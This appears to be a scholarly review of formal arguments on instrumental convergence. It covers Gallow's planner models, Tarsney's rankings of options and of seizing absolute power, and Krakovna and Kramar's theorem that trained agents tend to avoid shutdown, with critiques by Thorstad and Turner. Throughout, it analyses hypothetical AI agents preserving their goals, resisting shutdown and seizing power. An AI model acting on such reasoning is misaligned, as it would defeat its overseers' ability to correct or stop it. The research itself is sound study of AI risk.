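Gallow shows how sophisticated and resolute agents differ with a puzzle in which Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it predicted that Sia would later hand one back. Sia will learn the prediction before making that choice unless it first gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. Once Sia knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand one back. If it stays ignorant and treats its own choice as evidence of what was predicted, it will hand one back. A sophisticated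 Sia therefore gives up the 90 and ends up with 9 paperclips, while a resolute Sia learns the prediction, still returns one as planned, and ends up with 99.

In a simpler decision, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, she has ten plans, one for each prize. If all ten resulting worlds have the same distribution of values, each is equally likely to be the best, so Sia takes the first prize with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. The bias towards acts that allow more choices later can therefore be very large. The calculation is the same as for a very patient agent offered candy, except that it has no discount rate.

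Gallow explains that a resolute Sia tends to wait because most plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated Sia tends to wait because it compares the first prize with the best of all the later ones. He warns that the strength of this tendency may differ between the two kinds of planner, but here it is the same because Sia's desires don't change and no predictor is involved, so both planners aim for the same prize.

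### Keeping one's desires

The bias towards preserving desires appears in a decision with two prizes, a and b. If Sia keeps its present desires, it can later take whichever prize it prefers. If it changes them, its new desires will make it take a.

Suppose first that Sia cares only about the prize. If Sia prefers a, keeping and changing are equally good, and if it prefers b, only keeping is optimal. So keeping is always optimal, while changing is optimal half the time.

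If Sia also cares whether its desires change, three worlds matter: it keeps its desires and takes a, keeps them and takes b, or changes them and takes a. If the values of these worlds have the same distribution, each world is the best with probability 1/3, so Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3. If Sia could not foresee which prize it would take after the change and gave each an even chance, the probability of keeping its desires would be about 70 per cent for normally distributed values, because changing them would also leave more to chance.

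In this example, the bias towards keeping desires is a case of the bias towards more choices, because Sia has two outcomes to choose from if it keeps its desires and only one if it changes them. This result depends on sophisticated planning. A resolute Sia could plan to change its desires and take b anyway. There would then be two plans that keep its desires and two that change them, and keeping would be best only half the time.

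Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list but describes a case where it fails. Sia wants to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it changes Sia's goal to pressing the right button, and pressing the right button restores the original goal. The best way for Sia to achieve the current goal therefore includes changing it.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects even the general tendency. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. In Gallow's model, abandoning a goal is an act that Sia evaluates beforehand, by the desires it still has. Abandoning the goal can then have a lower expected utility than keeping it, in which case choosing to abandon it would be irrational by the usual standard.

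### Why he finds no general bias towards survival or power

Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia may leave more to chance by improving its own intelligence, since it cannot foresee what a more intelligent version of itself would choose. If Sia is novel and disruptive, its survival may make history harder to predict than its death would. Eliminating humanity might make the later future more predictable, but a plan to do so would depend on how people responded.

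The bias towards more choices doesn't clearly favor seeking power either. Other agents create occasions for decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer decisions. And an act that allows more choices may not guarantee them. Gallow's example is Russian roulette, where Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round with a one in six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again.

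Suppose the game allows at most two rounds and every possible ending has the same normal distribution of values. The probabilities are:

| Plan | Chance of death under the plan | Probability that the plan is best |
|---|---|---|
| take the safe option at once | 0% | 36% |
| play once, then stop | 17% | 33% |
| play twice | 31% | 31% |

Sia plays the first round with probability 64 per cent. Taking the safe option is the most likely single plan because its outcome is certain, but the two plans that begin with playing are together more likely. Each additional round would make Sia more likely to play the first. In this version, a sophisticated Sia takes the safe option as often as a resolute one because Sia cares only about how the game ends. Gallow says the sophisticated Sia would take it more often. A difference can arise if Sia also cares about which plan it has adopted.

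The example shows that an agent can stay alive without keeping its choices open. The safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide, which is unusual for a living agent. If death is what ends Sia's choices, Gallow's result about pairs of acts favours survival. Any one plan for continuing to live is better than certain death now with probability 1/2, and having other plans can only raise the chance that at least one is better. Continuing is therefore at least as likely to be best as dying, however uncertain its results. If continuing lets Sia choose between two certain worlds, each with the same distribution of values as death, it is best with probability 2/3.

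Gallow accepts that a bias towards more choices may coincide with a bias towards survival or power in particular decisions. He objects to the claim of a general bias, citing decisions where Sia is no more likely than not to pursue most of the means on Bostrom's list. However, Bostrom claimed only that these means help in a wide range of situations. A few exceptions do not show how wide that range is, and Gallow does not estimate it because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face.

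Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments for convergence may fail if nothing is known about an AI system's goals. They suggest that assumptions about the system's environment could strengthen the case for convergence. For example, if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and kept them from achieving most of their goals, desires for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

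### Single plans and first steps

In 2023 Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on an online forum. A commenter objected that its models contained nothing like gaining resources or improving technology, and that the result about pairs of acts concerned one-off choices, where an agent has no chance to put itself in a better position for later. The commenter proposed an environment with a million time steps and a state made up of a thousand numbers. Each edit changes one number slightly, and improving technology makes later edits larger. The commenter expected that the agent would improve its technology early for the vast majority of random goals.

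Gallow replied that he wanted results about every decision, not about one model, and that his treatment of planning extended them to sequences of choices. For any two plans, a resolute Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. He saw two competing biases in the commenter's environment. One favors early steps that allow more choices later, because more plans begin with them. The other favors plans that leave less to chance, and the plans that begin with those steps may leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

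In Russian roulette, the larger number of plans outweighed their uncertainty, but the reverse can also happen. Suppose one first step leads to a choice between two certain worlds, and another leads to a choice among three gambles, each spread evenly over a huge number of worlds. All three gambles are worth almost exactly μ, so the first step with fewer plans is best whenever either of its two worlds is worth more than μ, which happens with probability close to 3/4.

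The commenter then made the objection more precise. The question is how often the best sequence begins with an improvement, so the sequences should be grouped by their first step before counting them. Comparing two complete sequences, such as a million small edits and one improvement followed by 999,999 larger edits, does not answer it. The commenter also removed both of Gallow's biases from the environment by making every result certain and keeping the number of available actions the same after an improvement.

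A smaller version can be checked exactly. The state is a single number that starts at 0, and Sia has ten steps. At each step it can move the number up or down by 0.01 or improve its technology, after which each move changes the number by 0.1. Suppose Sia cares only about the final number, and the value it places on that number is equally likely to rise or fall at a constant rate as the number increases. Ten small moves can take the number at most 0.1 from 0, while one improvement followed by nine larger moves can take it 0.9 from 0 in either direction. Improving technology first is therefore best whichever direction Sia prefers. Yet Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans with different final numbers, because each direction favours a different plan.

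The commenter is therefore right about the logic, because even odds between every pair of plans are compatible with near certainty about the first step. In Gallow's own example of the ten prizes, any two plans are equally likely, but Sia waits 90 per cent of the time. Waiting is strongly convergent as a first step, even though no plan is convergent, since each plan has a probability of exactly 1/n.

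But the commenter's environment does not produce convergence under Gallow's assumptions about desires. Suppose each complete history in the smaller version has its own independent value, all with the same distribution, and Sia always has three actions available. Each first action then leads to 3⁹ = 19,683 histories, so the best history is equally likely to begin with any of the three. The probability that it begins with improving technology is exactly 1/3, so there is no bias. Larger moves help only if nearby worlds have similar values, so that Sia has to go some distance to reach a much better one. The commenter suggested drawing goals from a Gaussian process, a random function that can be smooth in this way, "or any other high entropy distribution", but independent values also have a high entropy distribution, and they remove the effect.

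Other replies in the thread questioned the independence assumption, since an agent should usually value similar worlds similarly. Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find for modeling Sia's desires as random, and asked critics which they would use instead. The constant-rate desires in the smaller example meet his first two assumptions but not independence, and that change alone raises the probability of improving technology first from 1/3 to 1.

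## Exclude one outcome or favour one: when no general ranking exists

In the exchange about Gallow's model, the chance that an agent improves its technology first depended on whether similar worlds have similar values. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney avoids taking a side on such questions by making only a few assumptions about a random agent's goals. He counts a tendency as convergent only if it appears under every distribution that meets those assumptions. Some comparisons between options have the same answer under all these distributions, but the answer to others varies, and three outcomes are enough for this to happen.

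### A random agent and three degrees of convergence

The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which every path ends in an outcome. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and the agent's utility function gives each a number from 0 to 1. The agent receives no reward along the way. Each plan produces a lottery, a list of each outcome's probability, and the agent follows a plan with the highest expected utility. An option's value is therefore the expected utility of the best lottery it leaves available. The agent can also randomize between plans, so any mixture of available lotteries is available too.

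Tarsney calls such an agent random if its utility function comes from a distribution with three properties:

- **Symmetric:** rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes does not change how likely they are.
- **Regular:** every region of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability, so the onlooker rules out no kind of goal in advance.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent that is indifferent to everything has in effect no goals.

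If two options tie, the agent picks one at random.

Turner and colleagues counted the rearrangements of a goal that favour each action. Symmetry makes all the rearrangements equally likely, so the fraction that favour an action is the probability that it is favoured. Tarsney drops Gallow's further assumptions that utilities are independent and balanced around their mean.

Suppose a ranking puts one option above another, and a random agent chooses between the two. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher option as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher option, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher option with probability 1. Each condition must hold under every distribution with the three properties.

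### More lotteries to choose from

Turner's POWER averages how well an agent can do over one distribution of rewards. Tarsney instead treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, which doesn't depend on any distribution over goals. In the simplest case, one option offers every lottery the other offers and some more. An agent with a random utility function is then strictly more likely to choose the larger set. The larger set can't be worse, since it includes the best lottery in the smaller one. For some utility functions, an extra lottery is better than anything in the smaller set, and it stays better if the utilities change slightly. These functions therefore fill a region with positive volume, which has positive probability by regularity.

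The larger set's advantage can be small. If one option leads to outcome A and the other to a choice between A and B, a random agent with no tied utilities prefers B half the time and otherwise chooses either option with equal probability, so it picks the larger set with probability 3/4. If the choice is between 100 certain outcomes and the same 100 plus one more, the probability is only 50.5 per cent. The larger set's optimality probability would be 1 in both cases, because that measure counts ties in full.

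Economists have studied the same kind of ranking. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered people who regard a set of opportunities as at least as good as any of its subsets, and showed that they choose as if uncertain about their own future tastes. With a random reward function, by contrast, only the onlooker is uncertain about the agent's tastes, because the agent knows them.

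A stronger result applies when the larger set contains the smaller one in its interior. The agent could then start from any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. Under this condition, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. For example, one option might give three outcomes equal chances, while the other lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes does better by raising the probability of its favourite. The condition is demanding because it fails whenever the smaller set lets the agent rule out even one outcome completely.

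Tarsney argues that these results give some support to familiar claims about survival and information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could produce that lottery by doing nothing, survival keeps it available, usually along with others. Free information doesn't remove any lotteries either, because the agent can act as if it had learned nothing.

Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealisation and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The argument about survival requires that an agent that survives and does nothing leaves the world exactly as it would be if the agent had been destroyed. If people spend money guarding a system that is still running, or if the agent's existence is part of the outcome, the survivor cannot bring about the lottery that would follow its destruction, so neither set of available lotteries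 contains the other.

### Relabelled copies

Options that lead to different outcomes can still be compared after relabelling. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, in which going up leads to one fixed lottery and going down leads to a choice between two:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

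Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first lottery for going down. Going down therefore offers a copy of the lottery above, plus a second lottery. A random agent is still equally likely to go either way, because the second lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and goes down and takes the second lottery if it prefers outcome 2.

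Tarsney shows that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger set if that set contains the copy in its interior. Suppose one option gives three outcomes fixed chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The other starts from 30, 50 and 20 per cent and lets the agent shift up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. The agent prefers the fixed lottery only if outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 by more than a quarter of the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes. With independent uniform utilities, it chooses the flexible option with probability 7/12, or about 58 per cent.

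Both results about copies need a condition that Tarsney does not impose. He allows any relabelling, including one that moves three outcomes round in a circle. For example, moving each probability in the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) one place along gives (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). Each lottery is a relabelled copy of the other, so if the results held for this relabelling, a random agent would choose them equally often. But suppose the agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. The first lottery is better if the favourite is outcome 1, and the second is better if it is outcome 2 or 3, so the agent chooses the second with probability 2/3. A regular distribution must also give some weight to all other utility functions, but that weight can be arbitrarily small.

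Letting the agent shift up to five percentage points in the first lottery doesn't change its choice in any of these cases, so the result about interiors fails too. Both results hold if applying the relabelling twice restores the original labels, as it did for the exchange at the junction.

### Dropping one outcome or raising one

Even with that condition, many pairs of options remain unranked. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be convergent, even weakly. With three outcomes, the proof uses these two options:

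- Drop: the agent picks one outcome to exclude, and each of the other two then has probability 1/2.
- Raise: the agent picks one outcome to favour, which then has probability 3/5, while the other two have 1/5 each.

| Utilities | Value of dropping | Value of raising | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | drop |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | raise |

Rearranging the utilities does not change these values, because the agent chooses which outcome to drop or raise. A random agent is almost certain to drop an outcome if its utilities are almost always some arrangement of (0, 1, 1), and almost certain to raise one if they are almost always some arrangement of (1, 0, 0). Both distributions can be symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. At least one of them therefore contradicts any complete ranking, whether it puts one option above the other or declares them equal.

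The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, an agent that is content with all but one gets 1 from dropping and 11/12 from raising. An agent that wants only one gets 1/9 from dropping and 1/4 from raising.

A numerical score for power can't avoid this problem. One natural score, which Tarsney considers, is the highest probability that the agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all possible sets. For a single outcome, that probability is 1/2 with dropping and 3/5 with raising. For a pair, it is 1 with dropping and 4/5 with raising. The empty set and the full set always contribute 0 and 1. The average over all eight sets is 0.6875 for dropping and 0.65 for raising, so the score ranks dropping higher, even though agents with a single favourite outcome choose to raise.

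Tarsney explains the failure by distinguishing easy-to-please agents from hard-to-please ones. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly ideal and mainly wants protection against a few bad ones, while a hard-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly worthless and wants better odds of the few good ones. Avoiding bad outcomes and reaching good ones require different kinds of power, and symmetry does not determine which kind a random agent is more likely to need.

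The problem arises even without a later choice. A random agent with one favourite outcome chooses the lottery (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) over (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) with probability 2/3. If it instead has one outcome to avoid and values the other two equally, it chooses the second lottery with probability 2/3. In Tarsney's pair, the reversal is nearly complete because each agent can adapt the lottery to its own utilities.

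Work on freedom of choice also uses partial rankings of this kind. In *Notes on Effective Freedom*, Foster fixes a collection of preference orderings and ranks one set of alternatives above another only if, under every ordering, the first set contains something better than everything in the second. How many sets can be ranked this way depends on the collection. For instance, if an onlooker knew that an agent wanted to avoid one outcome and liked the others equally, dropping would always rank above raising.

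### How often a random agent drops

Tarsney leaves quantitative results to future research, but notes that one can calculate them if each outcome's utility is an independent uniform draw from [0, 1]. For dropping and raising, the calculation is short:

1. Sort the three utilities and call them a, b and c, from lowest to highest.
2. An agent that drops will exclude the worst outcome, which gives it (b + c)/2. An agent that raises will favour the best one, which gives it (a + b + 3c)/5.
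3. Subtract the second value from the first and multiply by 10. The result is 5b + 5c − 2a − 2b − 6c = 3b − 2a − c, which equals 2(b − a) − (c − b).
4. Dropping is therefore better exactly when twice the lower gap, b − a, exceeds the upper gap, c − b. In other words, b must lie more than a third of the way from a to c.
5. Once the lowest and highest of three uniform draws are known, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between them. It lies more than a third of the way up with probability 2/3.

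So the agent drops an outcome with probability 2/3 and raises one with probability 1/3. Dropping also has the higher average value, 5/8 compared with 3/5.

Even when the utilities are independent, the result of the comparison depends on the shape of their distribution. In each row of the next table, the three utilities are drawn independently from one distribution, and low utilities become more common from top to bottom.

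| Each utility is | Probability of dropping |
|---|---|
| the square root of a uniform draw | 74% |
| a uniform draw | 67% |
| the square of a uniform draw | 53% |
| the cube of a uniform draw | 43% |

Agents are more likely to choose dropping with the square and raising with the cube. As the power increases further, they become even harder to please, and the probability that they choose dropping approaches zero.

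Gallow's assumption of balance around the mean would prevent this reversal if the utilities were also independent draws from one continuous distribution. The middle utility would then be as likely to fall in the upper half of the interval between the other two as in the lower half. It would therefore lie more than a third of the way up at least half the time, so the agent would be at least as likely to drop as to raise. Whether that assumption is reasonable for AI systems depends on how they acquire their goals. Not knowing those goals is no evidence that their utilities are balanced in this way.

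### Absolute power and its price

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Such an agent can always obtain its favourite outcome, so no other position is better for it, whatever its utilities. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can therefore rank absolute power at the top, even though many positions below it remain unranked. Complete control is unrealistic, but Tarsney argues that the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be nearly as attractive.

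This is correct for expected utility, which changes only slightly if control is slightly imperfect. Tarsney says that choice probabilities change continuously too, but they can jump when options tie. Suppose an agent can already obtain either of two outcomes with certainty, and absolute power would add a third. One third of random agents prefer the third outcome. The rest can get their preferred outcome either way, so they toss a coin, and a random agent chooses absolute power with probability 2/3. Now suppose the new position guarantees no outcome with more than 99.9 per cent probability. Agents that prefer one of the first two outcomes would lose slightly by moving, which is enough to keep them where they are because they were previously indifferent. The probability of choosing near-absolute power therefore falls to about 1/3.

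Tarsney allows that an agent may not seek absolute power if its prospects are already very good or if it would have to give up a great deal to get it. He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when it has a limited chance of success and would lose a lot by failing, but he does not calculate this.

A small model shows how much the case for trying to seize power depends on the alternative. The model has three outcomes with independent uniform utilities. An attempt to seize power gives the agent its favourite outcome if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. An agent that doesn't try gets either an even lottery over all three outcomes or the option to exclude one.

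| Chance of success | Agents that try, if the alternative is an even lottery | Agents that try, if they could drop an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% |

At a 60 per cent chance of success, four in five random agents try if the alternative is the even lottery, but only one in five try if they could instead exclude their worst outcome. The prize is the same in both cases. The difference nearly disappears when success is almost certain.

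In the model, failure is the worst thing that can happen to the agent, but this doesn't follow from Tarsney's three conditions. Suppose failure instead leads to one particular outcome, such as shutdown, and shutdown is one of the three outcomes with random utilities. A third of agents would then prefer shutdown to the other two outcomes. Even with a 10 per cent chance of success, about 53 per cent of agents would try for power rather than accept the even lottery, whereas none would if failure were always the worst outcome. Calling an outcome bad for an agent assumes something about its goals, so anyone who relies on bad outcomes to deter an agent is no longer assuming complete ignorance about what it wants.

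In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith names four factors that determine whether seizing power is rational for an AI system:

- how good its best alternative is
- how much it values the power
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it
- how much it dislikes trying and failing

If a system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that it did not object to. Carlsmith concludes that only a very weak form of instrumental convergence would then be needed, because some benefit from holding power would be enough. If a system lacks this advantage, all four factors matter and the case is harder to make. Tarsney similarly expects that we can learn relatively little from convergence about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for absolute power,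 and where pursuing power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet private life.

The loss of a quiet life also raises a problem for Tarsney's definition of absolute power. If outcomes record how the agent reached them, an agent that has seized power can no longer bring about any outcome in which it never seized power, so seizing power could not lead to absolute power in his sense. Tarsney recognises that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail.

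Seizing power can still be the more likely choice under such a description. Suppose each of the three outcomes has two versions, one in which the agent seizes power and one in which it does not, and all six have independent uniform utilities. An agent that seizes power can pick the best of the three versions with a seizure, while one that refrains gets an even lottery over the other three. If an attempt to seize power always succeeds, the agent makes one with probability 5/6, compared with probability 1 when the outcomes do not record whether it seized power.

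In this calculation, an agent is as likely to enjoy seizing power as to dislike it. Tarsney considers this the natural assumption for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's basic preferences. The assumption fits people poorly. Thorstad observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that very few people seek total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

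One person's absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and will not give way. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power also means taking it from others.

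## A trained agent offered shutdown: from random goals to learned ones

Tarsney's random agent could have almost any utility function. Training narrows the range to goals consistent with how the agent behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents with the remaining goals would still tend to avoid shutdown. They conclude that most would, in situations different enough from those in training.

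### Goals that fit the training data

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards from a function its designers chose, and changes its behaviour in response. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent comes out of this process with a goal, which they represent as a reward function of its own. It need not be the function the designers used. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not, and define the training-compatible goal set:

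A reward function is training-compatible if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under that function.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end lead to the same behaviour, and both are training-compatible. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the coin.

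A simplified version has two levels, each with two outcomes. In the training level, going left leads to an empty square and going right leads to the end, where the coin is. In the new level, the coin is on the left and the end is still on the right. There are 24 ways to assign four different reward values to these four outcomes. Training rules out the 12 in which the empty square is worth more than the end with the coin. Of the other 12, six send the agent to the coin in the new level and six send it to the end without the coin, so the training data leave the odds in the new level even.

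In the experiment that Krakovna and Kramar cite, the trained agent ignored the relocated coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end both fit the training data, and the definition does not explain why the agent learned the second goal.

### The shutdown theorem

The agent now arrives in a state it never visited in training. One action always leads to shutdown, a terminal state that is also new to it. The other actions lead elsewhere, and some of the states the agent can reach through them are recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning the agent to them. All rewards are zero or positive. Shutdown gives its reward only once, unlike the terminal states in the earlier examples.

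Suppose an agent offered shutdown can't return to any training state, and n of the recurrent states it can reach each have a discounted visit count above 1. Then, among the training-compatible rearrangements of any reward function, at least n times as many make the agent avoid shutdown as make it choose shutdown.

If every training-compatible goal is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n+1), which is 1/2 for one recurrent state and 99 per cent for 99. The proof applies Turner and Tadepalli's result about retargetable procedures:

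1. Let x be one of the recurrent states and V its discounted visit count, with a visit at the first step counting as 1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward is at least V times the reward of x. Since V is above 1, shutdown has the higher reward, unless both rewards are 0.
2. Swap the two rewards. Going to x now earns at least V times the higher reward, while shutdown earns the lower one once. Shutdown is no longer optimal.
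3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap doesn't change any reward it received there. The new reward function is still training-compatible.
4. Swapping with a different recurrent state puts the high reward in a different place, so the n swaps never produce the same reward function twice.

The discount rate γ determines which recurrent states count. If the agent first reaches x after k steps and can then stay, V is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). A state one step away counts at any γ above 0, and a state two steps away counts at any γ above 1/2. The threshold is about 0.82 at ten steps and about 0.97 at a hundred.

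### Where the assumptions matter

If the agent receives shutdown's reward only once, shutdown is optimal far less often than the n-to-1 ratio suggests. Suppose the agent can choose between shutdown and three rooms, each one step away, where it can stay forever. Rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and γ is 0.9. If the agent received shutdown's reward at every step, shutdown would be optimal for a quarter of reward functions. When it receives that reward only once, the reward has to be at least ten times the best room's, which happens for one reward function in 4,000.

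If we subtract 1 from every reward, the agent is penalised for each step. Shutdown then becomes optimal for 86 per cent of reward functions, because it ends the penalties. Adding the same number to every reward would make no difference if the agent kept receiving a terminal state's reward forever, but it reverses the conclusion here because the rewards stop at shutdown. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that rewards are never negative, and it doesn't apply when a designer penalises an agent for each step.

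Step 3 of the proof also needs more than the paper states. Whether an action was best in training depends on the rewards the agent could have reached as well as those it received. Suppose that in training the agent stayed in a room worth 1 per step and never tried a door. The door leads to the new state, worth 0, and from there to shutdown or a second room. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 9 from the next step on. If shutdown gives a reward of 5 once and the second room gives nothing, going through the door is worth about 4, so staying was best. After the swap, the second room gives 5 at every step, and going through the door is worth about 40. An agent with that goal would have opened the door during training, so the goal is not training-compatible.

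The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example that the agent cannot get from the training states to the states whose rewards are swapped. CoinRun meets this condition if the agent cannot walk from a level with the coin at the end into one with the coin elsewhere.

Shutdown itself must also be new to the agent. If designers train an agent to accept shutdown, and the shutdown state in the new situation is the same one, the data constrain its reward. Return to IID rewards and a terminal state that pays at every step. Suppose that in training the agent learned to choose shutdown over m other places where it could have stayed, and that the new situation offers n more, all one step away. Shutdown has the highest of all m + n + 1 rewards with probability 1/(m+n+1), and it has the highest of the first m + 1 with probability 1/(m+1). Dividing gives

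P(shutdown is optimal in the new situation) = (m+1)/(m+n+1).

| Alternatives rejected in training (m) | 3 new alternatives | 10 new alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 9% |
| 1 | 40% | 17% |
| 10 | 79% | 52% |
| 100 | 97% | 91% |

Experience of shutdown in training strongly affects the probability, even though the rewards of the new places are unconstrained. If an agent has preferred shutdown to a hundred alternatives, its reward for shutdown is probably very high. But if the world after shutdown in the new situation counts as a different state from the one in training, training no longer constrains its reward, and the probability returns to the first row. As with Dreamland, the answer depends on which states can have different rewards.

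Krakovna and Kramar present the result as conditional on the assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is chosen at random from the compatible set, that the discount rate is high, that rewards are non-negative, and that the new states are separate from the training states. They ask for work on how likely each assumption is to hold.

### Could the agent easily have had other values?

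In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects to the step from permuted goals to an actual agent, a problem he calls the "motivational inertness" of permutations. In his example, an agent at the junction with three exits gives shutdown a reward of 3, both rooms on the left 2, both rooms on the right 1, and the junction and the two entrances 0. This agent shuts down. A patient agent would go right if the rewards of shutdown and a right-hand room were swapped, and left if the rewards of shutdown and the lower left room were swapped instead.

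These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. Shutdown is the only average-optimal outcome in 321 of them, ties with another in 149, and is strictly worse than some other outcome in the remaining 1,210. Thorstad does not dispute that most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown, but he argues that the agent acts on the values it has, so the other arrangements are little evidence of what it will do. They would matter if the agent was lucky to have its values, meaning that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced one of the others.

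He tests that idea on himself. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who thinks robbing her is mildly good and helping her is terrible. He does not believe he could easily have been that person, even with different parents, genes and upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder, valued at −150 and −500, brings him no closer to committing a crime, even though 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions now rank a crime highest.

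Conditioning on training partly addresses this. The earlier theorems included every rearrangement, even those that training would have excluded. Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that would have produced the behaviour the designers saw. If training included the street crossing, helping and robbing can no longer be exchanged. The training data do not rule out any of the remaining goals, and in that sense their agent could have had any of them.

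That is still weaker than saying that it could easily have had them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the theorem's assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely. He argues that someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will walk away, because experience with theft and other animals carries over. If all training-compatible goals were equally likely, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would have at most an even chance of leaving the albino one alone, and every further option, such as using it to scare children, would lower that chance. He thinks this conflicts with what researchers know about current systems, which learn features such as theft and apply them in new cases.

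A simple mixture shows how much depends on this. Let q be the probability that a disposition to accept shutdown carries over from training. Otherwise, treat the goal as a random draw among the compatible ones, with a probability of exactly n/(n+1) of avoiding shutdown. The total probability of avoidance is

(1−q) · n/(n+1).

For q = 0.95, this is 2.5 per cent with one recurrent state and just under 5 per cent with a thousand. Adding recurrent states can at most double the probability, but changing q, which the theorem does not estimate, can move it to almost any value.

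CoinRun is a reason not to assume that q is close to 1. The agent carried over a tendency to run to the end, but its designers had wanted it to get the coin. An agent that never received a stop request in training might likewise learn to finish its tasks rather than to do what its operators want. Thorstad replies that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that the range of these errors narrows as systems train on more varied data. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do over a long task.

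Training can also aim at behaviour that few random goals would produce. Thorstad describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained on small grids, where the agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary agent often presses the button to get more coins. Cullen and colleagues used a reward designed to make the agent indifferent to the game's length but still collect as many coins as it could in the time it had. Their agents learned to choose between the short and long games almost at random and to play both nearly optimally. Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to the game's length will often miss coins it could have collected. But the experiment shows that a count over random rewards does not limit what a deliberately chosen reward can produce.

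### Turner's revision

Turner later rejected a more basic part of his framework, the use of a reward function to represent what a trained agent wants. In common policy-gradient methods, a network chooses actions, and the training program adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The reward controls the size and direction of each adjustment. The finished network may have no representation of the reward, and nothing in the procedure requires it to pursue reward. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to notice the rubbish and pick it up. The robot might come to want a tidy room, or it might only learn habits that work in rooms like the ones it trained in.

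If reward only shapes a network, it is a mistake to equate the share of reward functions that make avoiding shutdown optimal with the share of training runs that produce an agent that avoids it. Turner wrote that his first paper with Smith and colleagues makes this mistake strongly and that the one with Tadepalli makes it less. He thought at the time that the second paper "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". He was later harsher about both, calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and saying he had "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

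His criticism weakens Krakovna and Kramar's argument less, since they cite it and allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They still assume that the network has a goal that a reward function can represent, and that it pursues this goal optimally in situations it has never encountered. They also rely on the equal-likelihood assumption, which Turner criticizes on different grounds.

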